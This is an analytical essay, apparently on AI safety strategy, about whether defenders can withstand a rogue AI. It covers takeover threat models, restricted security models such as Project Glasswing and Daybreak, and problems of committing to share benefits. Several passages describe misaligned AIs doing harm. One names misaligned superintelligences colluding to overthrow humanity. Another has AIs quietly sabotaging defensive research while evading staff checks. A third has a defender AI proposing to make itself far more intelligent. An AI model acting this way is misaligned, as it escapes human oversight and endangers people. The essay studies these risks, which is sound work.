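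Tyre thinks an attack of this kind probably exists, because the attacker chooses the kind of conflict. If defenders had the advantage in nine kinds out of ten, the attacker could use the tenth. If each of the ten had an independent 90% chance of favouring defence, the chance that all ten did would be only 35%. New technology can also overturn the balance. Mounted knights dominated European battlefields until longbows and firearms made them vulnerable. AIs that do scientific research might produce changes of that size every few months, so defenders could soon lose any advantage they had.

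*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) makes the same argument under the name "single domain theorem". According to this theorem, the whole defence fails if attack wins in any one domain where victory is enough for a takeover.

The argument depends heavily on that proviso, as a reader of Tyre's analysis pointed out. Russia could choose among many ways of attacking Ukraine and still couldn't conquer it. German submarines did terrible damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany lost. Buterin has likewise said that having one domain where attack is easier isn't in itself a failure.

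Tyre wasn't sure what to make of this objection. He answers in part that Russia wanted to take Ukraine, and could have used nuclear weapons if it had wanted to destroy it. An AI that wanted to eliminate future competitors might have no such restraint. He also suspects that the wars people remember are a biased sample, made up mostly of close ones, because wars that one side would obviously win end quickly or never start.

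These are reasonable doubts about the historical examples, but they don't show that a decisive weak point exists. The attacker will choose the best front available, but even that may not be enough to win the war. If only two of the ten kinds of conflict could settle the whole war, the chance that defence had the advantage in both would be 81%.

### A defender without permission

Even if defence is technically possible, people may not let an AI carry it out. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that powerful, well-intentioned AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many situations. Attack may be easier than defence, the good AGIs may lack resources or people's trust, and they may need to prevent bad AGIs from being built at all. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems.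 He thinks people are unlikely to take the extreme measures that remain, such as preventing all AGIs by force or relying on friendly AGIs that don't let people correct them or switch them off.

In an online exchange about Yudkowsky's 2022 argument, one participant illustrated the trust problem with an example. Suppose DeepMind builds an aligned AI, and a year later Meta builds an equally capable one whose goal is to kill everyone. DeepMind's managers ask their AI what to do. It proposes to make itself far more intelligent, work out all the ways to destroy the world, and prepare a defence against each. Managers careful enough to have aligned the AI would probably think this was insanely dangerous and refuse. They would go back to publishing papers about cancer, and Meta's AI would eventually kill everyone.

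The same participant expected armed forces to hesitate before giving an AI full access to their computers, though the AI might need that access to stop an attacker from hijacking military drones. The companies that run power grids would hesitate too. Both would have good reason, because an AI with that much access could take over if its developers had made a mistake, but the delay would give an attacker time to act.

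A defending AI that obeys its owners also has to obey the laws that bind them, and otto.barten and Martin consider what that would allow. An AI working for a security company could protect clients' computers but do little elsewhere. A police AI would have to wait until the attacker broke a law within its jurisdiction. A military AI could act abroad, but might start a war. Meanwhile, the attacker could copy itself onto hacked servers and pay people with stolen money. The defender's advantages would include public credibility, legitimate funding and help from the authorities. Governments could also pass laws giving it more freedom, though people might come to regret living under them.

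Shared defence is attractive because it doesn't attack anyone's property, but that restraint is most problematic, and could be fatal, when a developer wants its AI to take over or doesn't believe that it could. A defender could stop the AI at once if the developer gave permission, but otherwise might have to watch a lawful project become dangerous.

Another participant in the online exchange suggested that the owner of the first aligned superintelligence could give other developers a safe design. Most would have an incentive to accept, since it would save them work. The more pessimistic participant asked what would happen if the first eleven accepted and the twelfth preferred its own approach. If each had an independent 95% chance of accepting, the chance that all twelve accepted would be 54%. If any declined, everyone else's defences would have to withstand whatever those developers built.

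### Many defenders against one attacker

People who are more hopeful about defence emphasise that the good AIs would probably start with far more resources. In the same exchange, one of them argued that an aligned AGI with a head start could use asteroids to build an enormous industry in space and make enough military hardware to block attacks on people. It wouldn't have to enter any other state's territory, although the plan might conflict with the Outer Space Treaty. A more modest suggestion was that AIs could look for pathogens and weapons locally and legally, so that one country could partly protect itself even if others refused to take part.

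A head start may also help the attacker. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that a company with an aligned superintelligence could prepare for any particular strategy, such as a biological attack. But he fears that its AI would lose to one six months ahead. He also expects aligning an AI to set a company back by more than three months, so careful companies would tend to be behind. Tom Davidson replied on the same page that a six-month lag seems tolerable, because a takeover would take years, as would building the infrastructure to resist it.

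A lead of a given length gives a larger advantage when AIs improve faster. If two AIs both double in capability every three months and one is six months ahead, it is always four times as capable as the other. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable. Buterin acknowledged on 80,000 Hours that this kind of accelerating growth could destabilise a world of many competing AIs. Whether a 64-fold advantage would be decisive depends on Tyre's question about the drones.

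A more basic difficulty is that the AIs designing the defenses might be misaligned too. Abram Demski, another commenter on Kokotajlo's page, pointed out that in the AI 2027 scenario the best AIs are all allied with each other, and they would design the defensive technology. They could fail to build the technology that would stop them, or build a poor version of it. Lukas Finnveden added that several misaligned superintelligences might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils.

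Having more companies wouldn't necessarily solve this. Demski expects that even hundreds of them would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. Suppose there are ten AIs, each with a 50% chance of being aligned. If the chances are independent, at least one of the ten is almost certain to be aligned. If all ten depend on the same training method, which either works or doesn't, the chance that any of them is aligned is still 50%. Spreading AI widely, as Buterin recommends, protects people much better against a tyrant with a monopoly than against a mistake that every developer makes.

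Davidson thought a company's staff might catch an AI that was sabotaging defensive research. They could ask it for the 50 most promising projects, ask human experts for a separate list, and treat any good idea the AI had missed as a warning. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could make a show of funding defensive projects while neglecting the few that mattered, and that the staff wouldn't agree on whether this was suspicious. Davidson's test would probably catch a crude saboteur, but it couldn't reveal a defence no human expert had thought of.

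Defences may also be late because nobody builds them before the first disaster. In another comment on the page, Yudkowsky asked where people could find an AI to talk someone out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built one beforehand. Buterin argues only that defensive AI could stay ahead if people put in the effort, but the question is a fair challenge to anyone who expects this to happen automatically.

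Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that protecting potential victims is better than hunting attackers where it is possible. But he points out that societies deal with murder by hunting down murderers, because making everyone wear body armour isn't feasible. He thinks the world could tolerate some misaligned AIs as long as the most powerful ones were aligned. The comparison with murder may overstate how well hunting would work against AI, since the police usually start looking for a murderer after somebody has died. An AI that could kill everyone would have to be caught earlier, when the evidence against it was weaker.

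### Software, pathogens and physical attack

According to otto.barten and Martin, attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security, while in physical conflict the advantage depends on the circumstances. They describe these ratings as speculative and used AI to help write the analysis, so the ratings deserve little weight. But the three domains do differ in ways that matter for a shared defence.

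Software may offer the best prospects, because a developer can remove a flaw completely. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* points out that an AI that finds flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. Schneier (2026) includes the headline that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found 271 "zero-days" in the Firefox browser, meaning flaws that Firefox's developers had had no time to fix. Attackers could have used these flaws to break into Firefox if they had found them first, which is one reason to restrict access to such models.

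Buterin expects defenders to win eventually because, if everyone has an excellent tool for finding flaws, developers will run it before release and leave attackers little to discover. He supported this in 2025 with a falling trend in bug rates, but an AI research tool had compiled the figures. His better argument concerns formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Bankless reports that in May 2026 he rejected the claim that AI bug-finding would make secure code impossible, citing AI-assisted verification as a major reason. A proof can't show that the specification was right, though, and Buterin accepts that flaws will persist where human intentions are complicated, but he doesn't think that applies to the code that keeps people alive.

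The transition could be unpleasant even if he is right. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* (2026) reports that most attackers are adapting faster than most defenders, and that attacks on smaller projects are multiplying. As a security firm, zkSecurity has some interest in alarming its readers, but the report is plausible, since small projects have few people to install patches. Slow patching matters a great deal when the attacker is an AI looking for computers to run on. If a patch reached 99% of a billion devices, ten million would still be vulnerable.

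Biological defense is harder because human bodies can't be patched overnight like software. Buterin estimates that cleaner air could reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate testing by a factor of 3, and even crude ways of strengthening immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together they would reduce it by a factor of 18, which he says would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

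Defensive technology would stop measles only if nearly everyone were covered. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity. If the figure is 15, and Buterin's measures cut transmission 18-fold where people adopt them and have no effect elsewhere, they would have to cover about 99% of transmission to stop the disease. For a disease that each infected person passes to three others, 71% would be enough. So the measures could prevent many pandemics without full adoption, but an attacker who could design a pathogen would presumably choose one that spreads as easily as measles.

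Politics may also slow the response. The pessimist in the online exchange noted that scientists designed a Covid vaccine in about a day, but that it did much less good than it could have because of failures of coordination and government. Buterin also excludes "mirror life" from his biological argument. These organisms would be built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules, and existing immune systems might not recognise them.

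Biological defence does have a great political advantage, because no country has reason to fear its neighbour's air filters. A leader could give the filters away without strengthening a rival's army, and the rival could accept them without trusting the leader.

How well physical defence works depends on the weapon. Against drones and robots, defenders can use sensors, lasers and interceptors, and whoever has more factories has an advantage, which should favour people over an AI that has just escaped from a laboratory. Against nuclear missiles, states mostly rely on deterrence, which may not work on an AI with no population to protect. Even without missiles of its own, the AI might start a nuclear war by tricking an early-warning system or bribing its operators, while it ran safely in a data centre in New Zealand. A defending AI would have to protect every nuclear state's warning systems,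 including those of states that didn't trust it. Self-replicating microscopic machines could be even harder to defend against, because the only defence might be to release other machines throughout the environment, which people would probably refuse to do.

An attacker could also combine these methods, for example by releasing a disease, blacking out the power grid, and using hijacked drones to bomb the factories that make protective equipment. A more optimistic participant in the exchange thought the attacker would still struggle to kill everyone, because survivors would isolate themselves, armies would guard food supplies, and each further pandemic would kill fewer people once everyone was being careful. These are good reasons to doubt a quick extinction, but they are less reassuring about a takeover, since an AI could gain control of the world while many people were still alive.

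In a comment on otto.barten and Martin's analysis, Seth Herd wrote that such defences might hold against AGI but not against a superintelligence that could invent and plan at a superhuman level. He expects them to provide months to years of extra safety. That would make them valuable, but somebody would still have to use the time to prevent superintelligence or align it.

### When a shield is a threat

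A rival will judge a defensive technology partly by what else its owner can do with it. If the leader offers to repair a rival's software, the leader's AI must first examine that software, and the rival can't be sure the AI will report every flaw it finds. The leader could avoid this problem by giving the rival the AI to run in private, but the rival could then use it to look for flaws in the leader's software.

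Many physical defences are also weapons. Buterin notes that Ukraine, which has almost no navy, destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet very cheaply. Ukraine protected its coast by sinking ships, and another country could use the same methods to blockade a neighbour. Buterin is wary of military technology because people may start working on it in response to the war in Ukraine and find a year later that it is being used in a different war, such as the one in Gaza.

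Some biological defences are intrusive too. otto.barten and Martin mention the possibility of a transmissible vaccine, which would spread from person to person like a disease. It could protect people whom doctors couldn't reach, but it would treat them without their consent and spread across borders. A government that discovered a foreign laboratory's engineered virus among its citizens might not believe it was meant to protect them.

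Monitoring for rogue AIs requires watching many computers, and perhaps the people who use them. Buterin cites a hypothetical world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. He also warns that a powerful AI could take over a central defence system and use it to attack. A network of many separate monitors, such as the "AI immune system" that Critch has proposed, would be harder to capture, but it might be about as intrusive for the people being watched.

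Defences that involve no surveillance, such as verified code and secure chips, have the opposite problem, because they would protect a careless laboratory as well as a hospital. If every data centre were secure against hackers, states could no longer carry out the covert sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to use against a reckless project. Giving everyone these defences could therefore reduce the harm that a rogue AI could do while making it harder to stop someone from building one. Buterin's signature scheme would help by giving outsiders a way to halt a project without breaking into it.

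The need for defensive technology can also become a reason to race. Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who considers defence against other AIs the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Pachocki adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". But competitors can't easily tell whether a company is hurrying to defend the world or to win, and its lead will grow in either case.

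A shield is most dangerous when it lets its owner attack without fear of retaliation, which was the usual worry about missile defence. Suppose a successful first strike would be worth 20 to the attacker, while retaliation would do 100 in damage and has a 90% chance of getting through. The expected value of striking is then 20 − 90 = −70. If the attacker has a shield that stops nine attacks out of ten, the chance of retaliation getting through falls to 9% and the expected value of striking rises to 20 − 9 = 11, so a purely defensive shield has made it worthwhile to start a war.

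Sharing the shield reverses this. If the victim has an equally good shield and would retaliate even after a failed attack, a first strike succeeds only one time in ten and is worth 2 − 9 = −7. An inferior copy might not be enough. If it stopped only half of all attacks, striking would still be worth 10 − 9 = 1, and it would have to stop more than 55% to make striking a losing choice. The victim would also be exposed from the moment the leader's shield worked until its own did, so it would have a motive to attack before the leader's was finished.

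## Who gained when AI security tools went to defenders first?

In 2026, the delay between a leader getting defences and everyone else getting them became a practical problem. Anthropic and OpenAI had each built AIs that could find serious flaws in software and work out how to exploit them, and each company gave chosen defenders access to abilities that it withheld from the public. These programmes are a small real-world test of handing out defensive technology, though neither was a pivotal act, because neither came close to ending the danger from advanced AI.

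### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. It believed that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it didn't plan a public release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, which they would use to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws.

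Taking part cost little at first. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Google and Microsoft joined even though they compete with Anthropic in AI. They could run the model through their own cloud services, so they probably had to trust Anthropic less with their code.

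### Daybreak and Astra

OpenAI's Daybreak programme began in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels added in August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer filters, and Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of OpenAI's own set of advanced security requests, while the main model in Blue completed 2%. Members must prove their identity, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about their work.

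An organisation without its own access to OpenAI's cyber models can hire one of the company's partners, such as Accenture, IBM or CrowdStrike. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that the partner keeps control of the model and the customer gets only the service.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that, days before this expansion, OpenAI had delayed a more powerful model, Astra, because its hacking abilities reached a critical level in safety tests. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September. It gave only a small group of testers the model's full hacking abilities, made the public version refuse advanced requests, and said it would widen access through Daybreak.

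OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6-Cyber found over 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system. In August, OpenAI was still working with developers to report and fix them. Anthropic's programme is easier to judge because the company publishes running totals of fixes as well as discoveries.

### Finding flaws was easier than fixing them

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that in the first month or so, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Companies could often fix flaws in their own code quickly. Mozilla, for instance, fixed all 271 Firefox flaws it found with Mythos Preview. Businesses using Claude Security, a tool that ran on one of Anthropic's public models, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

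By July, Anthropic's partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic took this figure from a survey of some of its partners and thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. But the figure counts flaws found, and a flaw is still dangerous until it is fixed.

The volunteers who maintain much open-source software couldn't keep up. Anthropic's public dashboard gives the company's own counts of the flaws it reported to them. Openwall (2026), an open-source security site, preserved the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November ones.

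| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers released 532 patches between the two dates, while the number of reports grew by almost 3,500. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because Anthropic doesn't hear about every patch, and it sent many reports without an independent check, so some of the unpatched flaws may not be real. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic had also removed duplicates from the November total.

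Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. The average presumably covers only those 75, so it leaves out the flaws that were taking longer. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. They were already dealing with many poor bug reports that other people had generated with AI.

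The bottleneck suggests that maintainers needed skilled help more than another list of flaws. TestingCatalog describes one source of help, OpenAI's Patch the Planet scheme, in which engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits check findings, remove duplicates and write patches before passing the work to a maintainer. Just over 30 projects had signed up, compared with the 680 that have received reports from Anthropic. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, nearly nine times its original donations.

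### What outsiders could confirm

The security expert Bruce Schneier criticized the first results in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, checked the details that Anthropic did release. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he found that about five months into the programme, Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but its ledger of individual findings showed only 202. Claude had also exaggerated the danger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those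 ratings to 51.3%. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings, only one of which was a confirmed security flaw.

Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the findings its reviewers checked were real, because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a withdrawal doesn't always mean a false alarm. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and issues a new one. Garrity still thinks AI tools are extremely useful for finding flaws.

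Some of the flaws would have been fixed without Glasswing, which reduces the credit it is due. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck notes that another team, AISLE, found and fixed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. These cases also suggest that attackers might have found some of the flaws without Mythos, which makes fixing them more urgent.

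The best independent evidence that the new models were unusually capable comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. Two models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. This supports Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos Preview, but it doesn't refute Schneier, whose complaint was about finding flaws rather than carrying out attacks.

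### A head start of months

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was very short. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish, and AISI dates both models to the same month. Developers of open-weight models are further behind these companies. Anyone can download open-weight models, run them without the developer's supervision and remove their safeguards, and nobody can recall them once they are public.

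In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the delay by testing two Chinese models. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse than GLM-5.2 on the simulations. For most of 2025, leading open-weight models had been six to ten months behind the frontier.

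If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched it between early August and early November 2026. On 2 November, almost seven months after Glasswing began, 88% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch, so defenders would have lost their head start long before the repairs were complete.

AISI warns against using its estimate this way, because it compared models from before the April jump, and open-weight developers may not repeat that jump on the same schedule. A later British and American test supports this caution. The Decoder reports that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on hacking tasks. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December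 2026 and June 2027, and even the later date leaves little time for maintainers who need years.

### The countries that had to wait

India had no members in Glasswing at first. Nasscom, which represents Indian technology companies, reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian firms maintain code used worldwide and should be included, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026). India's securities regulator was more wary, and in May it set up a task force on the risks of tools like Mythos, citing doubts about data confidentiality and the reliability of the results.

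On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing. They came from over 15 countries, with a few from India, and many supply power, water or healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access.

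Ten days later the American government showed how easily foreigners could lose such access. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two newer models, the public Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which was restricted to vetted organisations. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that day. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government seemed worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this order was neither transparent nor fair.

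The order lasted less than three weeks. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, describes a separate approval that let some American organisations regain Mythos 5 first. The order didn't affect Mythos Preview, so members could keep using that older model. But a power company abroad had learned that one government could cut it off from the newest defences without warning.

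In October, Anthropic opened its restricted models to more security teams through three levels of access. The highest level covers work on systems such as power grids and transfers between banks, and Anthropic and the American government jointly vet each of its members. In November, Data Ingenious, an email and software company in Jaipur, announced that it had access to the latest restricted model, Mythos 5.2. Access therefore widened considerably over seven months, but the American government gained a formal role in deciding who receives the highest level.

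### Better off than under which alternative?

Most people who use software gained something compared with what they would have had if Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview to itself. A Chinese company that runs Linux can install the same patches as an American one, without joining Glasswing or trusting Anthropic. The main exceptions are organisations that update slowly. A published patch can show attackers where the old flaw was, so someone who hasn't installed it may be in more danger than if nobody had found the flaw. Spies who relied on a flaw also lose when somebody patches it, whichever country they work for.

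Excluded organisations probably did better than they would have if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. A general release would also have given the model to attackers, and Anthropic said no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. The excluded organisations' best complaint is that Anthropic could have run an equally careful programme for qualified defenders in more countries from the start. An Indian bank that could have met the same security requirements as JPMorganChase had to wait about two months for a chance to join.

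The partners joined voluntarily, but maintainers received reports whether or not they had asked for them. Anthropic follows the industry's usual convention, which lets whoever reports a flaw publish it 90 days after discovery. A volunteer who can't write a patch in time therefore risks having the flaw exposed. This places a burden on people who never agreed to it, though it isn't coercion in the way that an attack on chips or data centres would be.

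Glasswing seems to have built some trust among companies, since direct competitors joined and Indian companies asked to be let in rather than objecting to the programme. The companies' reactions are a poor guide to how China or Russia would see it. In its launch announcement, Anthropic listed both countries, along with Iran and North Korea, as sources of state-sponsored attacks. It argued that "the US and its allies must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", and said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the programme was meant to give the US and its allies an advantage.

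Unreported flaws make this suspicion harder to dismiss. By November, outside reviewers had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of the findings they reviewed to maintainers. The rest include duplicates and already known flaws, but Anthropic says many are real and that it has lacked the capacity to report them. Some are presumably in software that Chinese and Russian organisations use. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding in its ledger so outsiders can later check that it hasn't altered the record, but they can't tell from the fingerprint who else saw the finding before there was a patch.

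## Can a leader credibly promise to share the benefits?

A software patch keeps working even if the company that found the flaw later turns hostile. Most other benefits a leader in AI could offer its rivals, such as a share of its profits or access to its best models, last only as long as the leader continues them. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could stop providing them without fearing anyone's response. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to build superintelligence might quickly raise its own army and bloodlessly disarm every other military power. It could then choose whether to hand power back, perhaps by publishing its models.

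### Why a generous offer may be worthless

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a peaceful bargain would leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is gaining power may promise to treat a weakening rival well, but it will later have the strength and a reason to break its word. The rival can foresee this, so it may attack while it still has a chance of winning.

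Suppose a pivotal act would create 100 units of wealth. Before the act, the rival could secure 30 units by using or threatening sabotage. Afterwards, it could secure only 2. The leader offers the rival 50 units in return for peace, but once the act has succeeded, the leader can pay 2 and keep 98. If the rival expects this, an offer of 50 is worth no more to it than an offer of 5. The rival needs something more than the leader's goodwill to believe any promise above 2.

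Partial trust might be enough for a deal. The rival should accept the offer of 50 if it thinks the leader is at least 58% likely to keep its promise. An offer of 90 would lower that threshold to 32%, but the leader would gain more by breaking its promise, so the rival might trust the leader less.

The leader could also transfer benefits in advance. If it handed over 28 units that it could never take back, the rival would end up with 30 whatever the leader did later. But most of the 100 units won't exist until after the act, and a leader with only 20 to spare today couldn't hand over 28.

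### Promising early

A promise is easiest to make before anyone knows who will have to keep it. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any profits too large to earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. The amount a company would owe depends on its profits relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

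| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company makes $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes about $488 billion a year, a little under 10% of its profits. For a company with a 1% chance of earning that much, they estimate the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. A company whose profits reached half of gross world product would owe about 44% of those profits.

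The low expected cost helps make the clause lawful, because American courts judge a company's decisions by what its directors could foresee at the time. It also makes the clause a weak guarantee, because a company that signed when the expected cost was low would have to pay when hundreds of billions of dollars were at stake. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and creative accounting, and they concede that the clause probably can't stop a company from flouting it. The money would also go to humanity in general, so a rival government couldn't count on receiving any particular amount.

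OpenAI abandoned a similar promise before there was any windfall to share. When it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it capped what investors could earn and promised profits above the caps to its nonprofit parent. Microsoft's cap was 100 times its initial investment, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. In late 2024, investors provided another $6.6 billion, which would become debt unless OpenAI adopted a structure without caps. OpenAI did so in October 2025, after reaching an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* reports that the nonprofit now owns 26% of the company and Microsoft 27%.

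The nonprofit may well be better off if OpenAI is only moderately successful, since it now owns a quarter of the company outright. But if AGI produces astronomical profits, which is the case the caps were meant for, the nonprofit will receive about a quarter of them instead of everything above the caps. OpenAI dropped the caps because it needed more capital. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure requires it to distribute profits above a threshold.

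In another early promise, OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company hadn't formally withdrawn the pledge, but its newer statements move away from it. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) doesn't repeat the pledge. Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before it proceeds, which is much vaguer and doesn't require OpenAI to leave the race. He also explicitly reserves the right to change course, as The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*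 notes. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared safety standards, but it also praised commercial competition for helping to prevent a concentration of power. If OpenAI believes this, it has a reason not to join forces with whoever is ahead.

Even if OpenAI kept the pledge, it would bind only the follower. It might end a race, but OpenAI would then depend on the winner to share the gains. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a competitor was careful enough to deserve help, and its founders' emails about DeepMind suggest it would be hard to convince.

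### What a country can take back

Dennis and colleagues write that countries leading in AI could share the resources for building it, access to finished systems, and the money these earn. A leader can withdraw some of these more easily than others. It can cut off access overnight, as the American government did to foreign users of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, or stop payments at the next budget. Chips in another country are harder to take back, and so are the skills of engineers trained there.

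Knowledge is the hardest benefit to take back. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in London, invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women and babies died whom forceps might have saved. Volvo developed the modern seat belt in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the design without paying royalties. Once those manufacturers knew how to make the belt, Volvo could no longer have kept its benefits to itself.

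Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, partly because inventors draw on knowledge that people all over the world have built up. They don't offer a detailed plan for delivering those benefits. A plan would face a trade-off, because the benefits a leader can't take back are often those it has most reason to withhold. Dennis and colleagues warn that shared AI technology could help people develop weapons. It could also narrow the gap between countries enough to draw a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Sharing money carries less of this risk, but the leader can stop paying.

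Countries could also be offered benefits as a reward for accepting safety rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposed international organisation that would certify states that met common standards. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with the others, so a country that wanted them would have to join. This might work well for countries that couldn't build AGI anyway, since they would give up little in return. They would still have reason to doubt that the benefits would continue. The United Nations asks rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 exceeded this. Dennis and colleagues add that a country that plans around promised benefits may be more vulnerable when they stop than if it had never been offered them.

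### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei proposed a more forceful bargain in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies, an "entente", would develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually, its remaining adversaries would be so isolated that they would be better off accepting the same offer than continuing to compete.

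The entente is partly positive-sum and partly coercive. A poor country that joined willingly could gain medicines and economic growth. China would get the same offer, but under threat from the coalition's superior military. It might still be better off accepting than refusing, and perhaps better off than in a race that ended in catastrophe.

The timing makes the commitment problem worse. In the earlier example, the entente would wait until the rival could secure only 2 units and then offer it, say, 20. The rival should then accept. But while the rival can still secure 30, it has good reason to stop the entente from gaining such a lead, perhaps by the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues predict.

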